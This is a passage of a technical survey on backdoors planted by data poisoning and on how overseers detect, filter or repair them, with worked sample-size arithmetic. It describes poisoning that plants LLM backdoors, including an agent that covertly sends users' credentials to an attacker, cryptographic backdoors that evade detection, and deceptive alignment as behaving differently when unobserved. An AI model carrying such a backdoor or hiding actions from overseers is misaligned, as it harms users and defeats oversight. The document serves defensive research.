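Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a large amount of clean training data does not protect a model from a small number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. The documents were designed to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

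The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, and its success rate fell over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training. Because they compared only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

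Writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before anyone inspects the data and the model.

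*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in agents, which are models that act by calling tools, for example to run commands on a computer. A backdoored agent behaves normally until the date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker without mentioning this in its replies.

One study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. It counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the result depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost the same training loss, but their backdoors fired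 on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

The share of poisoned examples also affected how often backdoors fired without their trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The clean data therefore helped the attacker by teaching the model not to misbehave when the trigger was absent.

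### When a backdoor leaks

Trusted tests can often find this backdoor because it sometimes activates without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues trained six main versions and gave each 1,000 ordinary requests. Five of the six each made the malicious tool call on two to six requests. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one such call, provided the overseer inspects the agent's actions as well as its written output.

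Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, makes the hidden behaviour leak more often. At a temperature of 1.2, one version showed the behaviour on about 1.3% of ordinary requests, so about 230 tests would probably expose it. A version with extra training against such leaks showed it on about 0.7%, so exposing it would probably take about 450 tests. These tests also need less verification than usual, because an overseer can recognise an unrequested upload of credentials without knowing the ideal answer to each request.

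Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored versions of the larger model had average scores across 18 benchmarks within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs caught every malicious call, with a false positive rate of 1.73%, but the malicious calls were all identical.

### What a fixed count does to theorems about α

Many theorems about poisoned data measure the threat by α, the fraction of the data that is clean. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor at any scale, α is a poor indicator of whether a backdoor is possible. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens came from poisoned documents, so α was 0.9999984.

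Under the earlier r²λ² rule for bounded data, this poison adds a squared error of less than three trillionths of r² to an estimated average. Doubling the clean text would reduce that error to a quarter of its size, but the backdoor would probably work as before. The rule is still correct, but a behaviour that appears only after one secret phrase barely affects an average.

Some guarantees do specify a number of training examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) discusses a method that combines many classifiers so that changing a fixed number of training examples cannot alter the result. The paper notes that the method can tolerate changes to only a limited number of examples while keeping its accuracy competitive.

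If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, auditing the training data also takes more work as the corpus grows. If m of n documents are poisoned, a random sample needs about 3n/m documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. For m = 250, that is 1.2% of the corpus. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the smallest models in the study trained on about 7 million documents and the largest on about 155 million. The overseer would have to read about 85,000 documents for the smallest models and 1.8 million for the largest, and recognise a poisoned document on sight.

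Fine-tuning data can be much easier to audit. If 1,000 poisoned examples are mixed with 3,181 clean ones, reading 11 examples at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. But someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't see the data.

### A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined adapters, small files of weight changes that users download and add to a public model. The adapters were trained to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model. A backdoored adapter labelled even a clear attack as harmless when the prompt contained the trigger phrase. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned training examples to the same 546 clean ones.

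| Poisoned examples added | Accuracy on clean tests | Attacks missed when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

The clean test set had 116 examples, so the gap between 95.7% and 94.8% is one example. A larger test set would measure accuracy more precisely, but it would reveal the backdoor only if some of its examples contained the trigger.

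The backdoor responded to more than its exact trigger, which cited a document from one series of internet standards. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other documents in that series activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of similar standards from other organisations did so only 17% of the time. An overseer who tries many phrases therefore has a better chance of finding the backdoor than if only the exact wording worked, but still has to come close to that wording.

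Lelle turned this into a test that puts about 20 phrases in front of known attacks and measures how often the adapter lets the attacks through. On 30 adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, the test caught all 30 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 25 or 26, depending on which of two scores Lelle used. The adapters it missed all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples and had learned the backdoor only partly. With a different trigger, one of the two scores failed completely.

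Lelle reports no false positives, but had only four clean adapters and set the cutoff at the highest score among them. On average, a new clean adapter would have a one in five chance of being flagged. The overseer can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below 53%. A target of 1% would require at least 99 clean adapters. Few overseers have that many trusted examples when each one is a whole model.

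### Comparing a suspect model with reference models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, also use trusted models. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and pays a company to train an image classifier. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe. It wants to find out whether the company has taught the classifier something extra, such as labelling pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The test has four steps:

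1. The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones itself. It doesn't know which backdoor the company might use, so it chooses its own.
2. It measures the distance between two models by how differently they respond to the same images.
3. It gives each model a score, which is its median distance from the clean models.
4. It picks the cutoff that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, and applies that cutoff to the company's model.

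Berta and colleagues report the results as Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, accuracy is (J + 1)/2. On the two main image tasks, the detector reached a J of 0.86 to 1.00 with the best settings, classifying 26 to 28 of the 28 models correctly (93% to 100%). An older detector that searches for small trigger patterns did no better than chance in five of six comparisons, since these backdoors have no such pattern.

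Twenty-eight models is a small sample, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. At an accuracy of 93%, if errors are equally likely on models with and without a trigger, the authority would wrongly accuse about 70 of every 1,000 honest companies.

The test was less accurate when the company tried to evade it by training the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. On a mixture of ordinary and evasive backdoors, accuracy rose only from 84% with 28 trusted reference models to 86% with 180. A company that suspects a test can also deliver a clean model.

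To build a reference pool, the authority needs the complete clean training set, the exact recipe and about 100 times the computation of one training run. That is feasible for a small image classifier. For a language model that costs $100 million to train, the pool would cost $10 billion. The authority also can't build a pool for a model that a company trained on private data.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

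Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an overseer who can see the whole training set, including the labels, cannot tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions about what natural data look like.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered collection tended to classify a picture as a cat whenever someone added a hat to it. The labels were correct and a real collection could contain many cats in hats, so nothing in the data marked the altered pictures as an attack.

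A model can have triggers that no attacker planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models that nobody poisoned. An overseer who finds a working trigger has therefore found a weakness, but not proof that anyone planted it.

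Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can often break it. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. If an attack breaks this assumption, some natural feature would have made a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one.

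More trusted data would help detect the planted hats, because it provides some of the missing knowledge about natural data. If cats wear hats much more often in the untrusted pictures than in the verified ones, something is wrong with the untrusted set, as with the $499 payments in the previous section. But the overseer would have to think to check for hats or compare many features. Trusted pictures would not help with the tennis ball, because it has the same effect in clean data.

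### Backdoors with a secret key

In Goldwasser and colleagues' results, the adversary trains the model and keeps a secret key. The overseer may have unlimited correct examples but only a realistic amount of computing time.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The adversary adds the checking procedure to the model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the adversary wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The adversary can turn any input into a trigger with a small change, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

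This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Running more tests would not help, because if a random input has one chance in 2^128 of containing a valid signature, testers would need about 10^39 tests by the rule of three. However, someone who can read the model's internals might notice the checking procedure, which this construction does not hide.

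The second construction hides a trigger even from an overseer who sees all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the second layer is trained. The adversary follows the training algorithm on the overseer's data, but draws the first layer's numbers from a rigged distribution. Telling that distribution from a fair one is as hard as certain problems about lattices that underlie much of the newer, quantum-resistant cryptography.

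In this case the model can have a backdoor even when every training example is genuine and verified (α = 1). It would help if the overseer could supply the random numbers. It would also help to have one input both with and without the trigger, because the adversary adds the same secret change to every input, and subtracting one version from the other reveals that change.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the second kind of backdoor survives when training adjusts all the layers, which is how most modern networks are trained. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also proves that an overseer can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, depending on properties of the true labels.

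### Defence against a randomly chosen trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found conditions under which a defence is possible. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function, which gives a yes-or-no answer to every input. The function must belong to a class that both sides know.
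2. Chance picks the trigger from the same distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must give a different answer from the clean function on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function it receives and run it on as many random inputs as it likes, but it isn't given the correct answers. The attacker's weakness is that it can't choose the trigger, which is random. If it could, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could do no better than guess.

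A defender with unlimited computing power can defend reliably if ε is far below 1/V, but not otherwise. Here V is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

To test whether an input is a trigger, the defender takes a sample of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the clean and backdoored functions differ. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the input being tested, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

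With the constants in the proof, the defender loses the game with probability of about 15Vε. For V = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 1.5%, and each vote uses about 200,000 inputs that nobody has to label by hand.

An overseer could combine this defence, which handles rare failures, with ordinary testing, which finds frequent ones. With V = 1,000, three million verified tests without an error show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million, and below that rate the voting defence is right at least 98.5% of the time. But the number of verified tests needed grows in proportion to V. If V is a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the same guarantee requires three trillion tests. The general voting method also takes exponential time.

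A defender with realistic computing power can still succeed if the class of functions is easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits, provided that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation are possible. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. More trusted examples would not help in that case, because the obstacle is the computing time needed to understand the function. Knowing how the attacker built the function could help, since a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger in the proof's construction.

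Sometimes the defender needs no data, as with a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of ending at a leaf 20 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs usually has to use a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that ends at one.

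Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because in deceptive alignment the trigger would come from the training data and the model's design instead of being chosen at random. Learning a replacement from the model's answers might also reproduce the problem, because a similar learning process caused it. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the one for decision trees does, but few such defences exist.

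### Learning a trigger from examples of it

An adversary who can only contribute training data has fewer options than one who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. In this setting, the overseer has full access to the model and knows the training procedure, but doesn't know the rule that determines which inputs are triggers.

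Kaneko proves that an overseer can reconstruct this rule with no more labelled examples than the attacker used, if its examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's and include triggers. The attacker's training procedure turned labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers, so the overseer can run the same procedure on another set of examples and get another such model. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

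Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the theorem. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a high value in one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognised new cases with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the overseer's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker's models nor the overseer's reconstructions did better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

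This does not contradict the impossibility results. The adversary in Goldwasser and colleagues' work edits the model or rigs the random numbers, and the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game chooses the function directly. Someone who plants text on the web can do none of these things. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attacks in which the adversary tailors the training inputs themselves to a secret key.

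The hard part for the overseer is getting examples of the trigger, and more clean examples don't make up for a lack of them. Some examples of the trigger may come from an investigation after an attack, or from people paid to attack the model. Kaneko also tried an existing search method that uses the model's weights to propose likely triggers. With this method, the overseer needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger was made of one or two strings of text, and about three times as many when it required three to eight strings at once. When the trigger required ten strings, most reconstructions failed even with 10,000 examples.

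## Removing poisoned examples and repairing a model

An overseer who suspects poisoning can remove the bad data before training or repair a model that has already learned from it. Verified examples help with both because the overseer can compare the unverified data with them.

### Weighting whole sources

In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) train one classifier on data from many sources and give each source a weight. The weights sum to 1, and sources that differ more from a trusted reference set get less weight.

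They measure this departure by the discrepancy Dᵢ, the largest gap that any allowed classifier produces between its average loss on source i and its average loss on the data that matter. For yes-or-no labels, the overseer can estimate Dᵢ by flipping the source's labels and training a classifier on the flipped data and the trusted set together. The source is suspect if a classifier can fit both well, because flipped labels from a source that agreed with the trusted set would contradict the trusted labels.

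With probability 1 − δ, the classifier that best fits the weighted data has an expected loss of at most

best possible loss + 4·Σ wᵢRᵢ + 2·Σ wᵢDᵢ + 6M·√(ln(4/δ)/2)·√(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of points from source i, M is the largest possible loss, and Rᵢ measures how easily the allowed classifiers fit random labels. The term with Dᵢ penalises weight on sources that differ from the target data, and the last term penalises reliance on too few points.

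Suppose an overseer has 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of ten others. Weighting all 1,100 reviews equally reduces the last term by 70% compared with using the trusted reviews alone. With M = 1 and δ = 5%, this reduction outweighs the penalty if the average discrepancy of the ten other products is below about 0.34. But the bound is loose, because even with no discrepancy its last term still allows 27 percentage points of extra error. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore keep only the form of the last two terms and choose the balance between them by cross-validation on the trusted set.

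The size of the reference set, k, does not appear in the bound, which takes the true discrepancies as given. In practice, the overseer has to estimate them, so k affects the result. For a linear classifier with f features, the error of each estimate is, by standard theory, on the order of √(f/k), which is 0.5 for 25 features and 100 reviews. Part of this large error is common to all the sources, because the overseer compares them with the same trusted set, and an equal increase in every source's discrepancy doesn't change their ranking. This may be why small reference sets worked in the experiments. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open how the benefit depends on k.

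One experiment used 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. The error rate was 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone, 31.2% with all the reviews merged and 28.9% with the weights applied. Even with the weights, the 95,600 extra reviews reduced the error by only 1.2 percentage points, although they were honest.

A second experiment used 500 trusted images of animals and 59 other groups of 500 images. When 50 of the 59 groups were corrupted, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images, the weighted method was clearly better than using the trusted images alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and about equal in the rest. When all 59 were corrupted, the two approaches were about equal in all 510 comparisons.

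Source weights are much less useful against a few poisoned examples in an otherwise good source. If a share q of a source is poisoned and the rest matches the target data, the source's discrepancy is at most qM, where M is the maximum loss. With 1% poison and M = 1, the discrepancy is at most 0.01, so the source keeps nearly all its weight. To remove that poison, the overseer has to judge individual examples.

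### One bad image among a hundred verified ones

Many defences against poisoning start from a set of verified clean examples. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five such defences for image classifiers after adding a few bad examples to their verified sets.

| Defence and its job | Verified images | With a pure set | With bad images in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 100 | Catches 99.95% | Catches 3.11% (1 bad) |
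| MNTD: find backdoored models | 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 (10 bad) |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack works 19% of the time | 63% (30 bad) |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack works 13% of the time | 82% (8 bad) |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 100 | Accuracy 91% | Accuracy 82% (20 bad) |

Methods vary widely in how well they tolerate errors in the verified data. MW-Net loses nine points when a fifth of its verified set is wrong, while one bad image makes the frequency detector useless.

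Human checking may not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators and gave each one 1,000 small images, 100 of which were poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the images with a flipped label, but missed over 86% of those in which the attacker had altered only the picture. They also flagged 9% of the clean images as poisoned.

At those rates, about 1% of the images that annotators approve would still have a flipped label, so a verified set of 100 approved images would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the pictures were altered instead, 9.5% of the approved images would be poisoned, barely below the 10% in the original data. Annotators might do better with larger images, since these were only 32 pixels wide.

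Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift picks a clean subset without any verified examples. It assumes that most of the data is clean and that poisoned items follow a different distribution, so a model trained on clean items should predict the poisoned ones badly. The method looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. It uses five separately trained models and randomly distorted copies of the images, averages each image's weights, and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

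Meta-Sift was tested against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. For each attack, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Five older automatic methods often did worse than random selection. In one test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of poisoned images when it used 100 images selected by Meta-Sift, and 89.3% when it used a set known to be clean.

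Picking some clean examples is easier than finding all the bad ones. When other researchers used Meta-Sift in reverse, to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average.

### Cleaning a dataset with 22 verified images

That reverse test comes from Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, who use verified examples of both kinds, clean and poisoned. Their method has four steps:

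1. Train a network on a separate image collection to turn pictures into lists of features, so that pictures with the same label have similar features.
2. Verify a few images from the suspect training set. For CIFAR-10, the default is two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in all.
3. Compare every other training image with these 22 and compute a score from its similarity sⱼ to each of them.
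4. Remove the image if its score is at least 0.5.

The score is a weighted share of poisoned images among the verified ones:

score = Σ gⱼ·exp(c·sⱼ) / Σ exp(c·sⱼ),

where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant c, which the network learns in the first step, sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. Suppose c is 13, one of the values the paper reports. An image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned images, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0 to the other 18 scores 0.93, so the method removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned images were also 0.6, it would score just under 0.5 and stay.

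The formula also suggests why the verified clean images should cover every class. The attacks alter ordinary images of one class, so clean images of that class partly resemble the poisoned ones. If the verified set has no clean image of that class, a clean image with a similarity of 0.5 to the two poisoned images scores about 0.99, and the method wrongly removes it. A random choice of 20 clean images has a 12% chance of missing any given class.

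Han and colleagues found that two verified poisoned images were enough to find most of the rest when the clean images were spread evenly over the classes. When the clean images were picked at random, the method needed about five poisoned images and also removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean ones. Covering the classes evenly mattered more than the total number of verified images, but it requires more clean images when there are many classes, since two per class means 400 for a collection with 200 classes.

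All the attacks in the main tests left the labels correct. Three of them used no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the method found 480 to 500 of them on average, but also removed about 270 to 505 clean images, or 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean data. (The paper's text gives 180 to 220 clean images, which does not match its table.) The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. Each setting had 20 trials, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

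Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, with success rates falling from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method found only about half of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six.

The figure of 22 does not include the work of finding two poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an overseer who checks images at random would have to check 200 on average to find two, and about 470 to have a 95% chance of finding two. The overseer would also have to recognise alterations that professional annotators mostly miss. The figure of 22 is therefore realistic mainly when an investigation has already found some of the poisoned images.

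### Correcting a model while it runs

Retraining on cleaned data is not always possible once a model is in use. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and correct its activations whenever a triggered input arrives. They assume that a trigger moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the picture shows.

Before use, FIRE averages the activations of a few clean images at several layers of the network. A separate detector then flags suspicious inputs. For each flagged input, FIRE updates the average activations of all inputs flagged so far and compares it with the clean average. It also compares flagged inputs with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, because such changes tend to damage a trigger more than the picture's content. FIRE uses both comparisons to estimate the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations.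 It subtracts this from the input's activations, starting with the earliest layer, and returns the first answer that differs from the original one.

Ahlers and colleagues tested seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset. By the tenth flagged input, the models gave the right answer on 42% to 89% of triggered inputs. Without a defence, they were right less than 10% of the time, except for one model in which the attack had not trained properly. Each correction took 12 to 26 milliseconds, while ZIP, an older method that cleans the image itself, took about 1.4 seconds or more.

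The default is 100 clean images, but for most attacks the results levelled off at about ten. This is plausible because the clean images are used only to estimate an average. However, the results were measured at the tenth flagged input, when the poisoned average was also based on only ten images. If both kinds of image vary equally, the variance of the difference between the averages is proportional to 1/k + 1/10, where k is the number of clean images. Raising k from 1 to 10 reduces this sum from 1.1 to 0.2, but raising k to 100 only reduces it to 0.11. More than ten clean images might still help with a longer stream of flagged inputs.

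FIRE also depends heavily on the detector. When 10% of the flagged inputs were actually clean, accuracy on triggered inputs at the tenth position fell by 1.2 points on average, and by 4.3 points when 20% were clean. Triggers may be very rare in practice, which makes even 20% hard to achieve. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger and the detector catches them all, its false positive rate must be at most 0.0025% to keep the clean share of flagged inputs to 20%. An overseer who sets the cutoff by ranking inputs against trusted ones, as in the earlier section on anomalies, would need about 40,000 trusted items to reach that rate, far more than the ten clean images.

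A false flag can also lead FIRE to replace a correct answer to a clean input with a wrong one, because FIRE returns the first changed answer it finds. The reported accuracies cover only triggered inputs, so they don't measure these errors.

### Finding and erasing a backdoor with an adapter

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) examine image classifiers for which the overseer has no known triggered input. They use LoRA, a common type of small adapter. They assume that a backdoor sends triggered inputs to one target class, and that the model therefore needs unusually little change to adapt further towards that class.

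For each class, the method trains an adapter on clean images from that class, then measures how large the resulting change is and how closely it aligns with the model's existing weights. The class with the smallest and best-aligned change is the main suspect. The method then repeats the test with artificial images generated from the model. If the main suspect is the same in both tests, only that class is repaired; otherwise, the method considers a few candidates.

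The repair method first searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to the suspect class. It then adds this pattern to clean images and trains an adapter to give the correct labels anyway. If the search finds only a pattern spread over the whole image, the method instead trains the model briefly on clean data.

The adapter method uses clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. With 20% of the training data poisoned, it named the right class 87% of the time. When it did, the attack still worked on an average of 20% of triggered inputs after the repair, with a median of 10%. With I-BAU, from the earlier table, the attack worked on only 8%, but the repaired models averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 78% for the adapter method.

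Weaker poisoning is much harder to find. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method selected about three of the ten classes on average and included the right one in 42% of cases. A random choice of three classes would include it about 30% of the time.

An overseer usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so Arazzi and Nocera also ran the procedure on 48 clean models. It raised a false alarm on 12 of them, or 25%. The false alarm rate was 42% for models with ten classes and 8% for those with more. If 1% of the models an overseer examines have a backdoor, at least 96% of alarms would be false at the overall 25% rate.

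When the adapter method repaired a clean model by mistake, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average over the 12 false alarms, and never by more than 4.7. Two older methods, NAD and I-BAU, lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. The comparison is tilted toward the adapter method for two reasons. Its repair rule rejects any version of the model that loses more than five points, so a larger loss was impossible. Also, the figures for the older methods come from repairing every clean CIFAR-10 model, whereas the 12 false alarms were spread over several datasets. Still, the gap is so large that the adapter method probably does disturb clean models less.

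The same rule keeps the version on which the attack works least often. An overseer without the real trigger could only estimate how often the attack works from the reconstructed pattern, so the repair might work less well in practice than in the tests.

### Attackers who know the defence

Arazzi and Nocera also tested an attacker who knows their detection rule and controls the whole training process. This attacker trains the backdoored model to keep the target class's activations close to those of a clean model. Detection became less reliable, but Arazzi and Nocera could not produce a backdoor that was both hidden and impossible to remove. The trigger had to spread over the image to escape the search for a small pattern, and a short period of clean training could then erase the backdoor.

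One trigger that covered the full image was an exception. Its success rate jumped between 0% and 100% from one round of repair training to the next. At least one round produced a good version of the model, but an overseer who doesn't have the trigger may not be able to tell which. The attacker in this test knew nothing about the repair procedure, so the results don't show how well the repair would resist someone who had planned for it.

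Even an attack not designed against this method can defeat its detection step. Against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, both adapter tests missed the target class on three of four network designs.

Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about their defense, but they expect that one could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two verified ones would reveal little about the rest. This would probably weaken the attack, but nobody has measured by how much. Ahlers and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about FIRE either. One of their seven attacks varies its trigger from input to input, and by the tenth triggered input FIRE still restored the right answer in 62% to 72% of cases. A model with several unrelated backdoors could be harder to repair, because the average of their directions may match none of them.

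### Why a few examples can be enough

The table compares the number of verified examples each method used and what else it relies on.

| Method | Verified examples | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | None | Most data are clean, and poison follows a different distribution |
| FIRE | 100 by default, about 10 often enough | A stream of flagged inputs, most of them triggered |
| SAGE | 20 clean and 2 poisoned, for ten classes | Other poison resembles the two known cases |
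| Frequency detector, MW-Net | 100 | An almost pure verified set for the detector, less so for MW-Net |
| Konstantinov and Lampert | 100 reviews or 500 images | Known sources, some of them good |
| MNTD, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | 1,000 | A verified set with very few bad images |
| LoRA as Oracle | 5% of the training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10) | One target class that leaves a visible mark on the weights |
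| De-Pois | 20% of the training set (10,000 for CIFAR-10) | A large verified share |

Han and colleagues report that the accuracy of De-Pois, an older detector of poisoned data, falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks to 0.5%, which would be 250 images.

All these numbers are far below the three million tests needed to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. The methods need so little data because they start with most of the information they need. FIRE receives triggered inputs from the detector, so it only has to estimate one direction and doesn't have to search for the trigger. The adapter method chooses among ten classes on CIFAR-10, which takes little data if the right one stands out. SAGE starts from confirmed examples of the attack.

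The same assumptions limit what a successful repair proves. Suppose a model has two backdoors and the detector has flagged inputs with only one of the triggers. FIRE may correct all of those inputs while the other backdoor still works. A backdoor built with a secret cryptographic key may also leave none of the marks these methods look for.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested linear classifiers on review text and image features. The results for the other methods in this section cover only image classifiers, and some would be hard to transfer to language models. A chatbot has no short list of classes for an overseer to examine one by one, and its backdoor may produce a different harmful answer each time. Brief training on clean data may not reliably replace these methods, since the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in a language model faded only slowly under further clean training.

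## Drawing, checking and protecting the trusted set

The sizes given so far assume that the trusted set is representative, that every item in it is correct and that the adversary hasn't seen it. If any of these is false, the formulas still give an answer, and a larger k usually makes the overseer more confident in a wrong result.

### A group that the trusted set leaves out

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's requests are in English and 5% are in Portuguese. The overseer has verified only English answers, and about 1% of those are harmful. The harmful rate in Portuguese could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is somewhere between 0.95% and 5.95%. That range would be just as wide with ten million verified English answers as with a thousand.

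If 5% of requests are in Portuguese, a random sample of 59 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one, as in the audit of a data source. But it contains only about three on average. For a 95% chance of getting at least thirty, the overseer needs about 790 draws. Even if all thirty answers were harmless, the true rate of harm in Portuguese could still be almost 10%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of requests, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 draws for one case and 40,000 for thirty.

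Stratified sampling is cheaper when the overseer can recognise the group before verifying anything. The overseer draws a chosen number of items from each group and weights the results by the groups' known shares:

estimate = Σ W_g · (average in group g), with variance Σ W_g² s_g²/k_g.

Here W_g is the group's share of all cases, s_g is the standard deviation within the group, and k_g is the number of trusted items drawn from it. The table compares ways to allocate 400 checks if 1% of English answers and 20% of Portuguese answers are harmful, for an overall rate of 1.95%.

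| How the overseer draws 400 items | Portuguese items | Standard error, overall | Standard error, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | 0.69 points | 8.9 points |
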